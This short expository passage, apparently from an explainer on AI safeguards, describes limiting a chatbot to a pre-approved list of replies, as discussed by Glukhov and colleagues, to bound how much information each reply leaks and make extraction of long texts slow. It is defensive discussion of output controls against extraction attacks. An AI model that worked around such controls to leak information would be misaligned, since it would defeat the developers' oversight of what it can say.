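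A developer can also reduce the variety of permitted outputs. Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which the system may return only replies from a pre-approved list. A chatbot with 1,000 approved replies can convey less than ten bits of information per reply, so extracting a long text from it would take many requests. The developer can also read every reply before deployment, and so know everything the chatbot can say without proving anything about prompts. Glukhov and colleagues warn that such a system is little more than a large lookup table, and it can still give an approved reply to the wrong question.
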